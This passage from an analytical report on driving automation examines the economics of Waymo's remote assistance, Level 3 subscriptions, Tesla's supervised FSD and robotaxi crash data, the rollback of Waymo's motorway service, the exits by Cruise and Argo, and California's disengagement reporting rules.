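Mileage gives a better estimate. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour, or 340 miles an hour for each agent on duty. If the cars average 15 to 20 mph, each agent covers about 17 to 23 cars on the road, which saves roughly 95% of driver labour. At an assumed $40 an hour per agent, remote assistance would cost about 12 cents a mile. Waymo keeps the exact number of cars per agent confidential, and these are averages, so it may be different at rush hour.

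One agent can help so many cars because each needs help only briefly:

*People needed = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × hours per request*

Suppose 100 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds. Together they need 50 minutes of help an hour, which one person could just about provide, but the company would want two or three people on duty because requests don't arrive evenly. If the same 100 cars needed constant watching, it would take about 100 people.

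In February and March 2026, seven companies answered questions from Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. Waymo said that an exchange typically lasts seconds, and the remote agent then returns to a pool to await a request from another car. The car keeps driving while it waits and usually resolves the question before the agent answers. Better software can also remove whole categories of request. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now.

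This depends on the vehicle staying safe if nobody answers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that a truck would then carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. A company could not pool remote staff in the same way to take over from Level 3 cars, because each person would have to start driving within seconds, over a mobile connection. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's typical one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to the Philippines, where half its agents work. Delay matters less when an agent only gives advice. Tesla lets its remote staff drive as a last resort, but at no more than 10 mph.

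Advising also avoids the vigilance problem, since the remote agent answers a specific question instead of watching for a rare failure. Agents can still give the wrong answer. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. All the companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

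None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles send requests for help, so outsiders can't tell whether Waymo needs so few agents because its cars rarely send them or because agents handle each one very quickly. Waymo also describes the agents as a small part of the workforce behind its fleet, alongside mechanics, cleaners and depot staff. The 95% saving therefore applies only to the work of driving.

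In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) doesn't expect companies to remove people entirely this decade, or probably the next. He warns that a company that reduces human involvement too far, or in the wrong way, could go out of business after a high-profile crash. Fleets may therefore keep people on call long after they stop paying anyone to watch, but those people will work in an operations centre and help many cars.

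### What an hour without driving is worth

The labour formula doesn't help with private cars, because the owner has to be in the car anyway and nobody pays them to drive. What a Level 3 car can give its owner is free time:

*Value per year = hours freed × value of an hour*

Mercedes charged American customers $2,500 a year for Drive Pilot. For someone who values an hour at $25, the subscription pays for itself only if it frees 100 hours a year. Over 250 working days, that is 24 minutes a day in slow motorway traffic and good weather, the conditions in which the system is permitted to drive. A commuter who got only six minutes a day would pay $100 for each free hour.

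In a model by Nunes and colleagues, owning and running a private car costs $0.95 a mile, or $1.40 with the owner's travel time included, which values that time at 45 cents a mile. At that rate, Drive Pilot would have to drive about 5,600 miles a year to be worth its price. This would take 139 hours at its top American speed of 40 mph.

Both calculations favor Level 3 because they count an hour on call as a fully free hour. If someone values that hour at half of an ordinary free hour, the subscription has to free 200 hours instead of 100.

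A system that worked at normal motorway speeds could easily free 100 hours a year for someone with a long commute. The early systems didn't work at those speeds, so their poor sales don't show that people place little value on their attention.

### Can enough buyers share the development bill?

A carmaker also has to recover its development costs. Developing motorway Level 3 costs up to $1.5 billion, about $750 million more than city-capable Level 2, according to the McKinsey survey reported by TimesLIVE. If 100,000 people buy the Level 3 system, the extra cost is $7,500 per buyer, more than BMW charged for the entire option. With a million buyers, it falls to $750.

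These are estimates from people in the industry, collected by a consultancy, not audited costs. According to Movemnt's *Latest McKinsey report concludes autonomous technology is developing rapidly*, the survey covered 91 decision-makers in January 2025. It therefore shows what the industry thought a year before Mercedes and BMW began to withdraw.

Opinion had moved against Level 3 by then. In McKinsey's *Where to next?*, 49% of respondents expected the mass market for private cars to centre on Level 2+ by 2035, while 39% expected Level 3 or higher, down from 52% in the 2023 survey. Respondents ranked high costs as the biggest obstacle to developing these systems, ahead of liability and regulation.

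Robotaxi software costs even more, over $3 billion in the same survey. But a robotaxi operator can hope to recover that money by saving on drivers' wages, while a carmaker selling Level 3 depends on customers who will pay for free time. BMW found too few such customers, though its head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that the company would pursue Level 3 if a workable business model emerged, according to S&P Global.

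### Why people pay for a car they must watch

Drivers pay for comfort as well as free time, so automation can be worth buying even if supervising it leaves them no free time. Google's volunteers found their commute less tiring even though they were supposed to supervise the car. A motoring writer for Axios credited Ford's BlueCruise and heated massaging seats with relieving her stress. We can't tell from reviews like this how much of the benefit came from the automation and how much from being less attentive than the system requires.

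Supervised systems are cheaper and work in more places, so the comfort they provide doesn't have to be worth much per hour to justify the price. At its American price, Mercedes' new supervised system costs about $1,317 a year. Someone who used it for 250 hours a year would pay about $5.30 an hour. A Level 3 subscriber who got 100 hours a year from Drive Pilot paid $25 an hour. Many people might pay $5.30 an hour to arrive less tired, even if they couldn't read on the way.

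Supervised driving has spread quickly. According to the IEA, about half of new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2 systems, up from less than 1% ten years earlier. Most of these are basic systems that require hands on the wheel and work mainly on motorways. The more capable Level 2+ systems were in 10% of new cars in China and 6% in the United States.

These figures are weaker evidence of what people will pay. A buyer may get the feature in a package they chose for other reasons, or never use it. In China, carmakers often include Level 2+ in the basic model, so the 10% partly reflects their pricing. The American 6% is more informative because carmakers there sell Level 2+ as a premium feature or a software subscription. Renewals after a free trial would be even better evidence, since those customers have already tried the system and can easily stop paying.

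Even so, supervised driving has reached far more buyers than Level 3, which is strong evidence against the commercial version of the claim for private cars. The claim is much stronger for fleets, because a company that pays one person to watch each vehicle can't recover the cost of the automation.

Chinese competition may make it harder for carmakers to charge separately for supervised driving, but a carmaker that leaves it out to save money could lose the sale of the car.

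## Why has Tesla kept expanding supervised driving?

Tesla has sold driving systems that need constant supervision since it released Autopilot in 2015, and it has never offered a Level 3 system. In September 2026 it had more paying users of supervised driving than ever before, while also running taxis with nobody at the wheel. Whatever safety, financial or legal pressures there are against supervised products, they had not pushed Tesla's off the market in more than ten years.

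### One product for almost every road

Autopilot kept a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead. In 2016 Tesla began selling a more ambitious system, "Full Self-Driving", before it existed. The price reached $15,000 by 2022, and Tesla told buyers that their cars already had the hardware to drive themselves one day. So far they have received Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that follows a route on city streets and motorways. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, warns in a footnote that drivers must actively supervise FSD and that it "does not make the vehicle autonomous".

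The rest of the strategy depends on that supervision. Because a driver is there to correct mistakes, Tesla can offer FSD on almost any road, whereas Mercedes had to restrict Drive Pilot to motorways it had mapped. The driver also stays legally in charge, which shields Tesla from most liability, though not all, as the *Benavides* verdict showed. The cars also send back driving data, which Tesla uses to train later versions. Tesla gets this data from paying customers, while Waymo had to pay safety drivers to collect its early test miles.

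On Tesla's *Earnings call Q3 2025* (2025), chief executive Elon Musk said there were millions of cars on the road that "with a software update become full self-driving cars". Under that plan, supervised driving is a stage that every Tesla goes through before it becomes fully self-driving.

### How many people pay for it?

Tesla reports the number of active FSD subscriptions each quarter in its filings. The earliest figure below is from Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), and the last is from ClubAlfa's *Tesla consegna 486.532 auto nel terzo trimestre, ma l’utile crolla del 43%*, an Italian report on the latest results.

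| Quarter | Active FSD subscriptions |
|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 0.85 million |
| July–September 2025 | 1.04 million |
| January–March 2026 | 1.28 million |
| April–June 2026 | 1.48 million |
| July–September 2026 | 1.74 million |

The number doubled in 18 months. More than 75% of the cars Tesla delivered in North America in the latest quarter came with a subscription, up from just over 55% in the previous quarter.

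Tesla's count of FSD "subscriptions" includes people who bought FSD outright as well as those who pay monthly, but excludes free trials. Tesla takes the definition from Musk's 2025 pay award, part of which depends on the total. Combining the two groups makes the figure harder to interpret, because someone who paid thousands of dollars in 2019 may have been betting on a driverless car, while a monthly subscriber is paying for what FSD does now and can cancel.

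Tesla set the American subscription at $99 a month in April 2024. If all 1.74 million users paid that, they would bring in about $517 million a quarter. The true figure must be lower, because people who bought FSD outright pay no monthly fee, but it may still be large compared with Tesla's operating profit of $718 million for the quarter. Tesla's spending on research and development, which also covers robots and AI, was $2.76 billion, so FSD brings in useful money but not nearly enough to pay for that work.

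Tesla is also taking supervised driving to new countries. The Netherlands approved it in April 2026, and eight more EU countries had followed by the end of September. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology company Tencent, puts European use since the first approval at over 100,000 people and 160 million kilometres. Tesla has agreed to give the system a much more accurate name in Europe, "Tesla Assisted Driving" (*Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows*, a Reuters report in The Standard).

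### How closely does the car watch its driver?

Tesla has both tightened and loosened its checks on drivers. At first, Tesla measured the attention of drivers using Autopilot only by the force of their hands on the wheel. In 2021 it began using the camera inside the car as well. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger alerts, after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Four months later NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked.

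In 2024 Tesla stopped requiring FSD drivers to tug the wheel regularly if the camera could see that they were watching the road. This made supervision easier without clearly weakening it, since the camera was the better check. In December 2025 Musk went further, saying that the latest version would let drivers text in some traffic conditions. Most American states ban texting while driving, and drivers can't watch the road constantly while reading a message.

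A company that earns money from monthly subscriptions has a reason to make supervision feel easy. If the driver has less and less to do while the car still needs supervision, the product becomes more like Level 3 without the guaranteed warning that a Level 3 car must give.

### Is supervised driving safer than driving by hand?

In November 2025 Tesla claimed that North American drivers using FSD travelled about 5 million miles for each major collision and 1.5 million for each minor one (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). Tesla counts a collision as major if it sets off the airbags or other restraints that cannot be reset. It attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the driver takes over at the last moment.

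Tesla compares this record with two others. One is the American average, which it calculates as total vehicle miles divided by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. The match is rough, partly because a lightly damaged car counts towards the American total if the other car needed a tow, even if its own airbags never went off. This makes human drivers look worse. The American fleet also includes many old cars without automatic emergency braking, and drivers of every age. The government figures don't separate motorways from other roads in a way that fits Tesla's data, so Tesla estimated the split from its own manually driven cars.

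Tesla's other comparison, between FSD and Teslas driven manually, is much better because it largely removes differences in the cars' age and equipment. Tesla calls it the most statistically valid of its comparisons. But owners choose when to use FSD. They may leave it off in heavy rain, or take over well before a junction that looks difficult, so the riskier driving is counted as manual.

The mix of roads can also make FSD look safer even if it doesn't reduce crashes. Suppose drivers crash once per 5 million motorway miles and once per million city miles, whether FSD is on or off. If 64% of FSD miles and 40% of manual miles are on motorways, drivers will travel about 39% further between crashes with FSD on. Tesla avoids the simplest version of this problem by reporting motorways separately, but it still puts wide suburban roads and crowded city streets in the same category.

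Some critics see the official crash reports as evidence that FSD is getting worse. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter hostile to Tesla's claims, Motorhead (2026) counted 950 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in which airbags deployed from January to September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. The average number of FSD subscriptions rose by only 58% over the same period. But subscribers may have let the car drive more, and the share of miles off the motorway rose from 36% to 42% between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026. The figures give reason to worry about the trend, but they don't support the headline, because a crash rate can rise and still be lower than that of human drivers.

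Tesla's data come closer to a fair test of the safety version of the unstable-middle claim than anything another carmaker has published. They make it unlikely that FSD with a driver is several times more dangerous than a driver alone, but they don't establish that it is safer.

NHTSA's investigations deal with particular failures. In October 2024 it opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another, covering about 2.9 million, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as driving through red lights and into oncoming lanes. NHTSA opens an investigation before deciding whether the cars are defective. But drivers were supposed to catch these mistakes, and in some cases they evidently did not.

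### From safety monitors to empty cars

In June 2025 Tesla started a small taxi service in Austin, Texas, using Model Y cars and a version of the FSD software. An employee, whom Tesla calls a safety monitor, sat in the front passenger seat. ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* explains that moving the monitor out of the driver's seat put the service in a higher category of automation, with its own crash-reporting rules.

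Musk had said Tesla's robotaxi service would reach half the American population by the end of 2025. By July 2026 it had reached a handful of cities in Texas and Florida, often only their outlying areas, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. Tesla began removing human monitors from some Austin cars in January. By late July, passengers had paid for 2.5 million miles, only 380,000 of them without a monitor.

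The driverless miles then grew quickly. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* reports that the total passed one million by 3 September, after Tesla took monitors out of most cars outside the San Francisco Bay Area. On the same day, Tesla began carrying the public in the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The total was close to two million by the end of the month, according to ABC Color's *Tesla reduce un 19,5 % su beneficio hasta septiembre* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* summarizes Tesla's new Vehicle Safety Report on the taxi service, which gives 3.1 million miles by 18 October, about two-thirds of them in Austin. Waymo had passed 220 million by the end of March.

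Vehicle counts are a poorer guide than miles, because a car that Tesla has built or registered isn't necessarily carrying passengers. TecnoAndroid reports 739 active vehicles in Texas. The fleet drove roughly 430,000 miles a week in the first half of October, or under 600 per car, which is less than half the average for a Waymo car. Many of Tesla's cars had probably been added recently, since the number of Cybercabs in Austin had grown from under 40 to over 300 in about a month.

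The operational design domain is also narrow. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* describes zones that cover only parts of each city, where the cars mainly use slow routes and mostly avoid motorways. In the Bay Area, California's rules still require a safety driver. The supervised product works in far more places but needs a person in every car.

### How often do the robotaxis crash?

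By mid-February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). Human drivers have one police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles, which would mean the robotaxis crash nearly nine times as often. But robotaxi companies must also report minor bumps that ordinary drivers wouldn't report to the police. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) estimates that humans crash about every 200,000 miles when unreported collisions are included, which would mean the robotaxis crash three and a half times as often.

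Even that comparison may be unfair to Tesla, because the median speed in its 43 robotaxi crash reports was about 1 mph, according to Webtekno's Turkish article *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The four driverless Cybercab crashes were all at 5 mph or less, and in one the car drove into a hole in a car park. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said in July that the reported incidents involved other road users hitting stationary robotaxis, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*.

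The driverless crash rate fell as mileage grew, which suggests improvement, though the numbers are small. Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes up to the end of September. Nine happened in roughly the first 400,000 driverless miles and 15 in the next 1.6 million, so the rate fell from about one every 45,000 miles to about one every 107,000. Motorhead presents the rise in crashes in August and September as a surge, but mileage rose much faster.

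Serious crashes matter more, and the accounts of them conflict. Tesla's safety report claims no injuries and no airbag deployments in 3.1 million driverless miles, a distance over which it estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes and 4.1 airbag deployments. If that estimate is right, human drivers would have less than a 2% chance of covering the distance without an airbag deployment. But Motorhead found that the federal reports include a driverless crash that put someone in hospital. Tesla may leave out some crashes, such as those with a remote operator at the controls, but its claim of zero injuries still needs an explanation. One injury crash would be far fewer than the estimated 9.1, though that estimate may be too high for cars that stick to slow streets.

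The crash reports also show that people still do some of the driving remotely. In five crashes, three of them since Tesla began removing monitors, a remote operator was steering the car. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't go on by itself. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Under Barbara Wendling's reading of the SAE levels, a car that needs remote steering is at Level 3.

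Regulators are also still examining the service. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified the Cybercab, with answers due by 30 October. The agency is also looking into reports of robotaxis speeding near schools.

### When will customers be able to stop watching?

Musk has promised for about a decade that owners would soon be able to let their cars drive unsupervised. The date given on the October 2026 earnings call was the second quarter of 2027. Elluswamy described a limited first stage. Owners could add their cars to Tesla's taxi network, and the cars would drive unsupervised only inside zones where the service already operates. An owner who commutes from outside a zone would still have to supervise at least part of the trip.

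On the same call Lars Moravy, a vice-president of engineering, said Tesla was "trying to get Cybercabs to customers" by the end of 2026. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, points out that a private buyer could not use one until unsupervised software arrived. Because Tesla has missed earlier dates, the zones are better evidence of its plans than the timetable is.

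Tesla has told owners of cars with its HW3 computer, which it installed from 2019 until a newer one began replacing it in 2023, that their hardware cannot support unsupervised driving. Some of these owners paid for Full Self-Driving in advance. Tesla has given them a lighter version of its latest supervised software but no clear plan for replacing the computer. Musk's claim that millions of cars would need only a software update was therefore too broad, and these owners will not get beyond supervised driving unless Tesla changes the hardware.

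### A stable middle and a slow exit

Tesla has relied on human supervisors in customers' cars for more than ten years, but it began removing safety monitors from its taxis after about seven months and had removed most of them within 15 months. The difference makes commercial sense because Tesla pays the monitors wages, while an owner who supervises their own car may pay Tesla $99 a month.

Tesla's supervised driving still far exceeds its unsupervised driving. European customers alone drove about 50 times as far with FSD between April and September as Tesla's taxis had driven unsupervised in total by the end of that period. This is strong evidence that a product requiring constant supervision can last, but weaker evidence about its safety.

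Someone who believes the middle is unstable could reply that FSD sells because people expect it to become driverless, as Tesla keeps promising. Subscriptions among HW3 owners could test this, because these owners now know that their cars will not drive unsupervised with their current computer, and those who pay monthly can cancel at any time. Any who keep subscribing are paying for supervised driving itself, but Tesla does not report their subscriptions separately.

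## Driverless in a few places or assisted everywhere?

Tesla sells supervised driving for almost any road but runs its driverless taxis only inside small zones. The industry had already split between these two approaches when *Automated and Autonomous Driving* (2015), a report from the International Transport Forum, the OECD's transport think tank, named them. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who objects to Level 3, was one of the report's two principal authors.

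"Something everywhere" means gradually improving the automation in ordinary cars, so that the driver does less and less. Traditional carmakers generally chose this approach. "Everything somewhere" means starting with driverless vehicles in a few easy places, then gradually adding harder places. Newcomers to the industry generally preferred it.

The International Transport Forum sketched how a newcomer might proceed. It could start on its own campus, in good weather and at low speed, along a route it had carefully mapped. It could then add nearby streets, a few other towns, and eventually higher speeds and more types of road.

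### What each strategy has to improve

A company that follows "everything somewhere" needs a very reliable car before it can carry passengers without a driver, and it must keep the car that reliable as it widens the operational design domain. A company that follows "something everywhere" starts with a wide domain because a driver corrects the car's mistakes, but it must make the car far more reliable before it can remove the driver.

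Suppose a supervised car needs its driver to prevent a crash once every 1,000 miles, and its maker would let the driver stop watching when that falls to once every million miles. The car has to become 1,000 times more reliable, which takes three tenfold improvements.

| Miles per needed intervention | How often an owner driving 12,000 miles a year must step in | Time for a test fleet driving 100,000 miles a week to meet 100 cases |
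|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Once a month | 1 week |
| 10,000 | Once every 10 months | 10 weeks |
| 100,000 | Once every 8 years | About 2 years |
| 1,000,000 | Once every 83 years | About 19 years |

Each improvement is usually harder than the last because engineers have fewer failures to learn from, and those that remain tend to have less in common. Faded lane markings might cause hundreds of similar mistakes that one software change could fix. A police officer waving traffic through a flooded junction is much rarer, and solving that case may not help with any other. A better general-purpose model could remove many unrelated failures at once, though, so some improvements may be easier.

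Owners can't judge the last stages from experience. Someone whose car needs help once every eight years will probably conclude that it can drive itself, although in this example it is still ten times less reliable than it should be.

Widening the domain can make a driverless fleet fail more often. Suppose a company's taxis have one serious failure per million miles on city streets, and it adds motorways, where they have one per 100,000 miles. If a tenth of the fleet's miles are on motorways, it now fails about once per 526,000 miles, nearly twice as often as before. But the company can undo this by taking its cars off the motorway, as Waymo has done twice.

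### How far Waymo has spread

Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, which brought it to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). By the end of October it was in 15, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026), though CNN later gave Waymo's own count as 13 "operating areas". Waymo also plans to open in London and Tokyo.

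Waymo is also expanding its service area within cities. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes a late-October expansion that extended Los Angeles service down the coast to Torrance and nearly doubled coverage on the east side of Orlando.

Waymo uses human supervision to prepare each new place. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that the company would begin there by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel. Constant supervision is a temporary stage in this strategy, but Waymo repeats it each time it enters a new country or city.

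Waymo's ridership grew quickly at first, tripling to 15 million rides in 2025. In May 2026 Waymo was giving 500,000 rides a week and aiming to reach a million a week that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). But GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a later Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, still puts the weekly total at about 500,000, with a fleet of more than 4,000 cars.

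California's official figures also suggest slower growth. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, a record but only 8% above April's peak. California accounts for roughly 70% of Waymo's national total, so the newer cities elsewhere add far fewer rides than their number implies. From July to September, Waymo's cars in California drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand or that Waymo was preparing new areas.

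Waymo still loses a lot of money. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports Waymo's results within a division called Other Bets. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) puts the division's loss for the third quarter of 2026 at $2.05 billion, on revenue of $372 million. The division includes other businesses, so Waymo's own loss isn't public. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October, so it can afford to keep expanding for now.

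### Chinese operators

Several Chinese companies also follow the "everything somewhere" strategy, so it doesn't depend on one unusually rich American company. Baidu reported 3.1 million driverless rides on its Apollo Go service in the third quarter of 2025, or about 240,000 a week, not far below Waymo's average of 290,000 a week over the year. Two smaller companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, each had just over 1,000 robotaxis around the end of 2025. These are the companies' own figures and are about a year old, so they don't show whether Chinese operators have since caught up with Waymo.

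### Waymo's trouble on motorways

Motorways matter to a taxi company because many passengers want to go to the airport. Koopman told The New York Times that airport trips are "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock", as quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*.

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's motorways in November 2025. It stopped in May 2026, after some of its cars drove into construction zones. A passenger who recorded one incident wrote that the car had driven through cones and that he had "felt utterly helpless". Waymo changed its software and returned to motorways at the end of July. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) describes the changes as better recognition of construction zones and better routing around them.

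On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another construction zone, near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended motorway rides in its other markets too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It went back to testing on motorways with specialists at the wheel. Waymo pointed out that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, but they happened after an update designed to prevent such incidents.

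Flooding caused a similar problem. In April an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, detected water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in. Anderson (2026) recounts in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* that a creek swept the car away. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that Waymo's interim remedy was to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. This made the cars safer but did not improve their ability to deal with water.

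Narrowing the domain can be an effective safety measure, but it limits the trips a service can offer. Waymo's motorway service in California was still suspended in July and returned only gradually in August. Its rides in the state averaged about 288,000 a week over those two months, 9% below June, then rose by about 24% in September. The suspension can't explain the whole dip, because it also covered June.

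### Why a driverless car can need frequent help

None of the companies that answered Senator Markey would disclose how often their cars request remote assistance, but California's figures give a partial answer. Waymo reported 161,824 remote assistance stops in the state from July to September, or one every 206 miles. At an average of 15 to 20 mph, each car stopped for help about once every 10 to 14 hours of driving.

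The illustrative supervised car needs help once per 1,000 miles, a fifth as often as a Waymo car, but its driver has to act before a crash, while a Waymo car can usually stop and wait for advice. A company can therefore remove the driver from a car that often needs help, provided the car can detect when it needs help and wait safely. The cars that entered construction zones didn't meet that condition.

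Waiting for help can also cause trouble. In December 2025 a substation fire cut power to more than 137,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but many froze instead, and the remote staff could not keep up with requests for help. GSMinfo reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, about 60 cars that people had to move by hand, and an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes. One remote worker can look after many cars only if they need help at different times, and a blackout, a flood or a large public event can make hundreds need it at once.

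### Ford, Volkswagen and General Motors turn back

Some companies tried to go driverless in a few places and gave up. Argo AI was testing driverless cars in several cities when Ford and Volkswagen closed it in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless vehicles at scale were a long way off and that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself. In 2023 Ford hired about 550 former Argo employees for a new subsidiary, Latitude AI, which works on driver assistance.

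Unlike its partner in Argo, Volkswagen kept pursuing robotaxis after the two companies closed the project. Its ID Buzz AD, an electric van designed to drive itself, uses technology from Mobileye. In December 2025, Scholz reported in *Mercedes-Benz is Working on Fully Autonomous Private Cars* that Volkswagen was testing the van in Berlin and planned to start in Oslo the following spring.

General Motors went further with driverless taxis before giving them up. It bought Cruise, a self-driving company, in 2016 and spent more than $10 billion on it. By 2022, Cruise was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco without safety drivers. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback, but the taxi had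 not detected that she was underneath it.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. In December 2024 General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It moved Cruise's engineers to driver assistance for private cars, building on Super Cruise, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

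The unstable-middle claim is that products leave the middle, but Ford and General Motors moved into it from the driverless end. Ford did so mainly because of cost. General Motors also gave financial reasons, but a crash and the loss of its permits had already interrupted Cruise's growth. Both companies hope to sell Level 3 cars in 2028, so they may see supervision as a temporary stage, as the claim would suggest, but such a stage can last for many profitable years.

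### Carmakers that pursue both strategies

Other carmakers now sell private buyers cars that drivers must supervise, while developing robotaxis separately. Mercedes offers driver assistance on city streets in the CLA and is preparing S-Class robotaxis for Abu Dhabi with Momenta, a Chinese self-driving company. Stellantis, which shelved its own Level 3 system, is working on robotaxis with partners including NVIDIA, Uber and Pony.ai.

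BMW has been more doubtful about driverless cars for private buyers. A spokesperson told Scholz that the shortage of buyers for Level 3 would be an even bigger problem at Level 4.

By working on both assisted and driverless cars, a supplier can spread the cost of its software and still earn money if one kind fails. Mobileye sells carmakers a supervised system called SuperVision and a driverless one called Drive. Momenta helped develop the assistance system for the Chinese version of the CLA, is working with BMW on assistance for China, and planned to test Level 4 cars with Uber in Munich in 2026.

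The cars themselves remain quite different. According to Scholz, the CLA has nine cameras and five radars but no lidar, while the ID Buzz AD has 13 cameras, nine lidars and five radars. Scholz argues that a driverless vehicle's extra sensors and backup systems currently pay for themselves only in a robotaxi, though using them in private cars too might let Mercedes produce them in larger numbers and make them cheaper. The chief executive of the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, He Xiaopeng, also favours sharing the technology between robotaxis and private cars. For now, most of these companies are developing two separate products.

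### Do supervised miles help to remove the driver?

The best argument that widespread assisted driving helps a company develop driverless cars is that it exposes the company to rare events sooner. At one failure per million miles, a company needs about 100 million miles to observe 100 failures. Assuming each of Tesla's 1.74 million subscribers drives 5,000 miles a year with the system on, together they would cover that distance in just over four days. Waymo's fleet, at four million miles a week, would take about 25 weeks. Customers also drive through snow, roadworks and small towns that a robotaxi company may not reach for years. Mobileye uses data from its customers' cars to build maps, which can help both supervised and driverless cars.

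But a supervised mile shows only what the car and driver did together. If a driver brakes as the car approaches some cones, the company doesn't know whether the car would have braked a moment later. It can replay the scene in a simulator, but the answer depends on how well the simulator predicts the car and the traffic around it.

The driver also takes over when a driverless car would need a fallback, so a supervised car gets little practice at choosing a safe place to stop, asking for remote help or dealing with the aftermath of a crash. Cruise's taxi failed at the last of these. Millions of recordings of people driving past roadworks might have helped Waymo's cars recognise a closed lane, but would have been much less useful for learning what to do after entering one.

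Experience so far doesn't settle the question. Waymo removed its drivers years before Tesla did, without data from a fleet of customers' cars. Tesla had that data for about a decade and still put safety monitors in its taxis, though its driverless mileage grew quickly once it removed them. The two companies also use different sensors and maps, so comparing them can't isolate the value of supervised driving. Customers' miles probably help most with ordinary driving and with finding rare hazards. A company still has to test whether the car can handle its own failures without relying on a customer to step in.

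## Do disengagement reports show when a car is ready to drive alone?

Before a company removes the safety driver from its cars, it needs evidence that the cars can drive alone. One obvious measure is how often the driver still has to take over. California required companies to report this every year for more than a decade, then dropped the requirement in April 2026 because its regulator had decided that the figures were of little use for judging safety.

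### What California counted

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and "deployment", which means offering the technology commercially outside a test programme. Under the old rule, a company with either kind of testing permit had to report its test miles on public roads and every disengagement, meaning a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or the safety driver had to take control to keep the car safe.

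Disengagement reports covered only part of the driving. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) lists the exclusions: private roads, other states, simulation, systems below Level 3 and anything done under a deployment permit. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system, so the reports didn't cover it.

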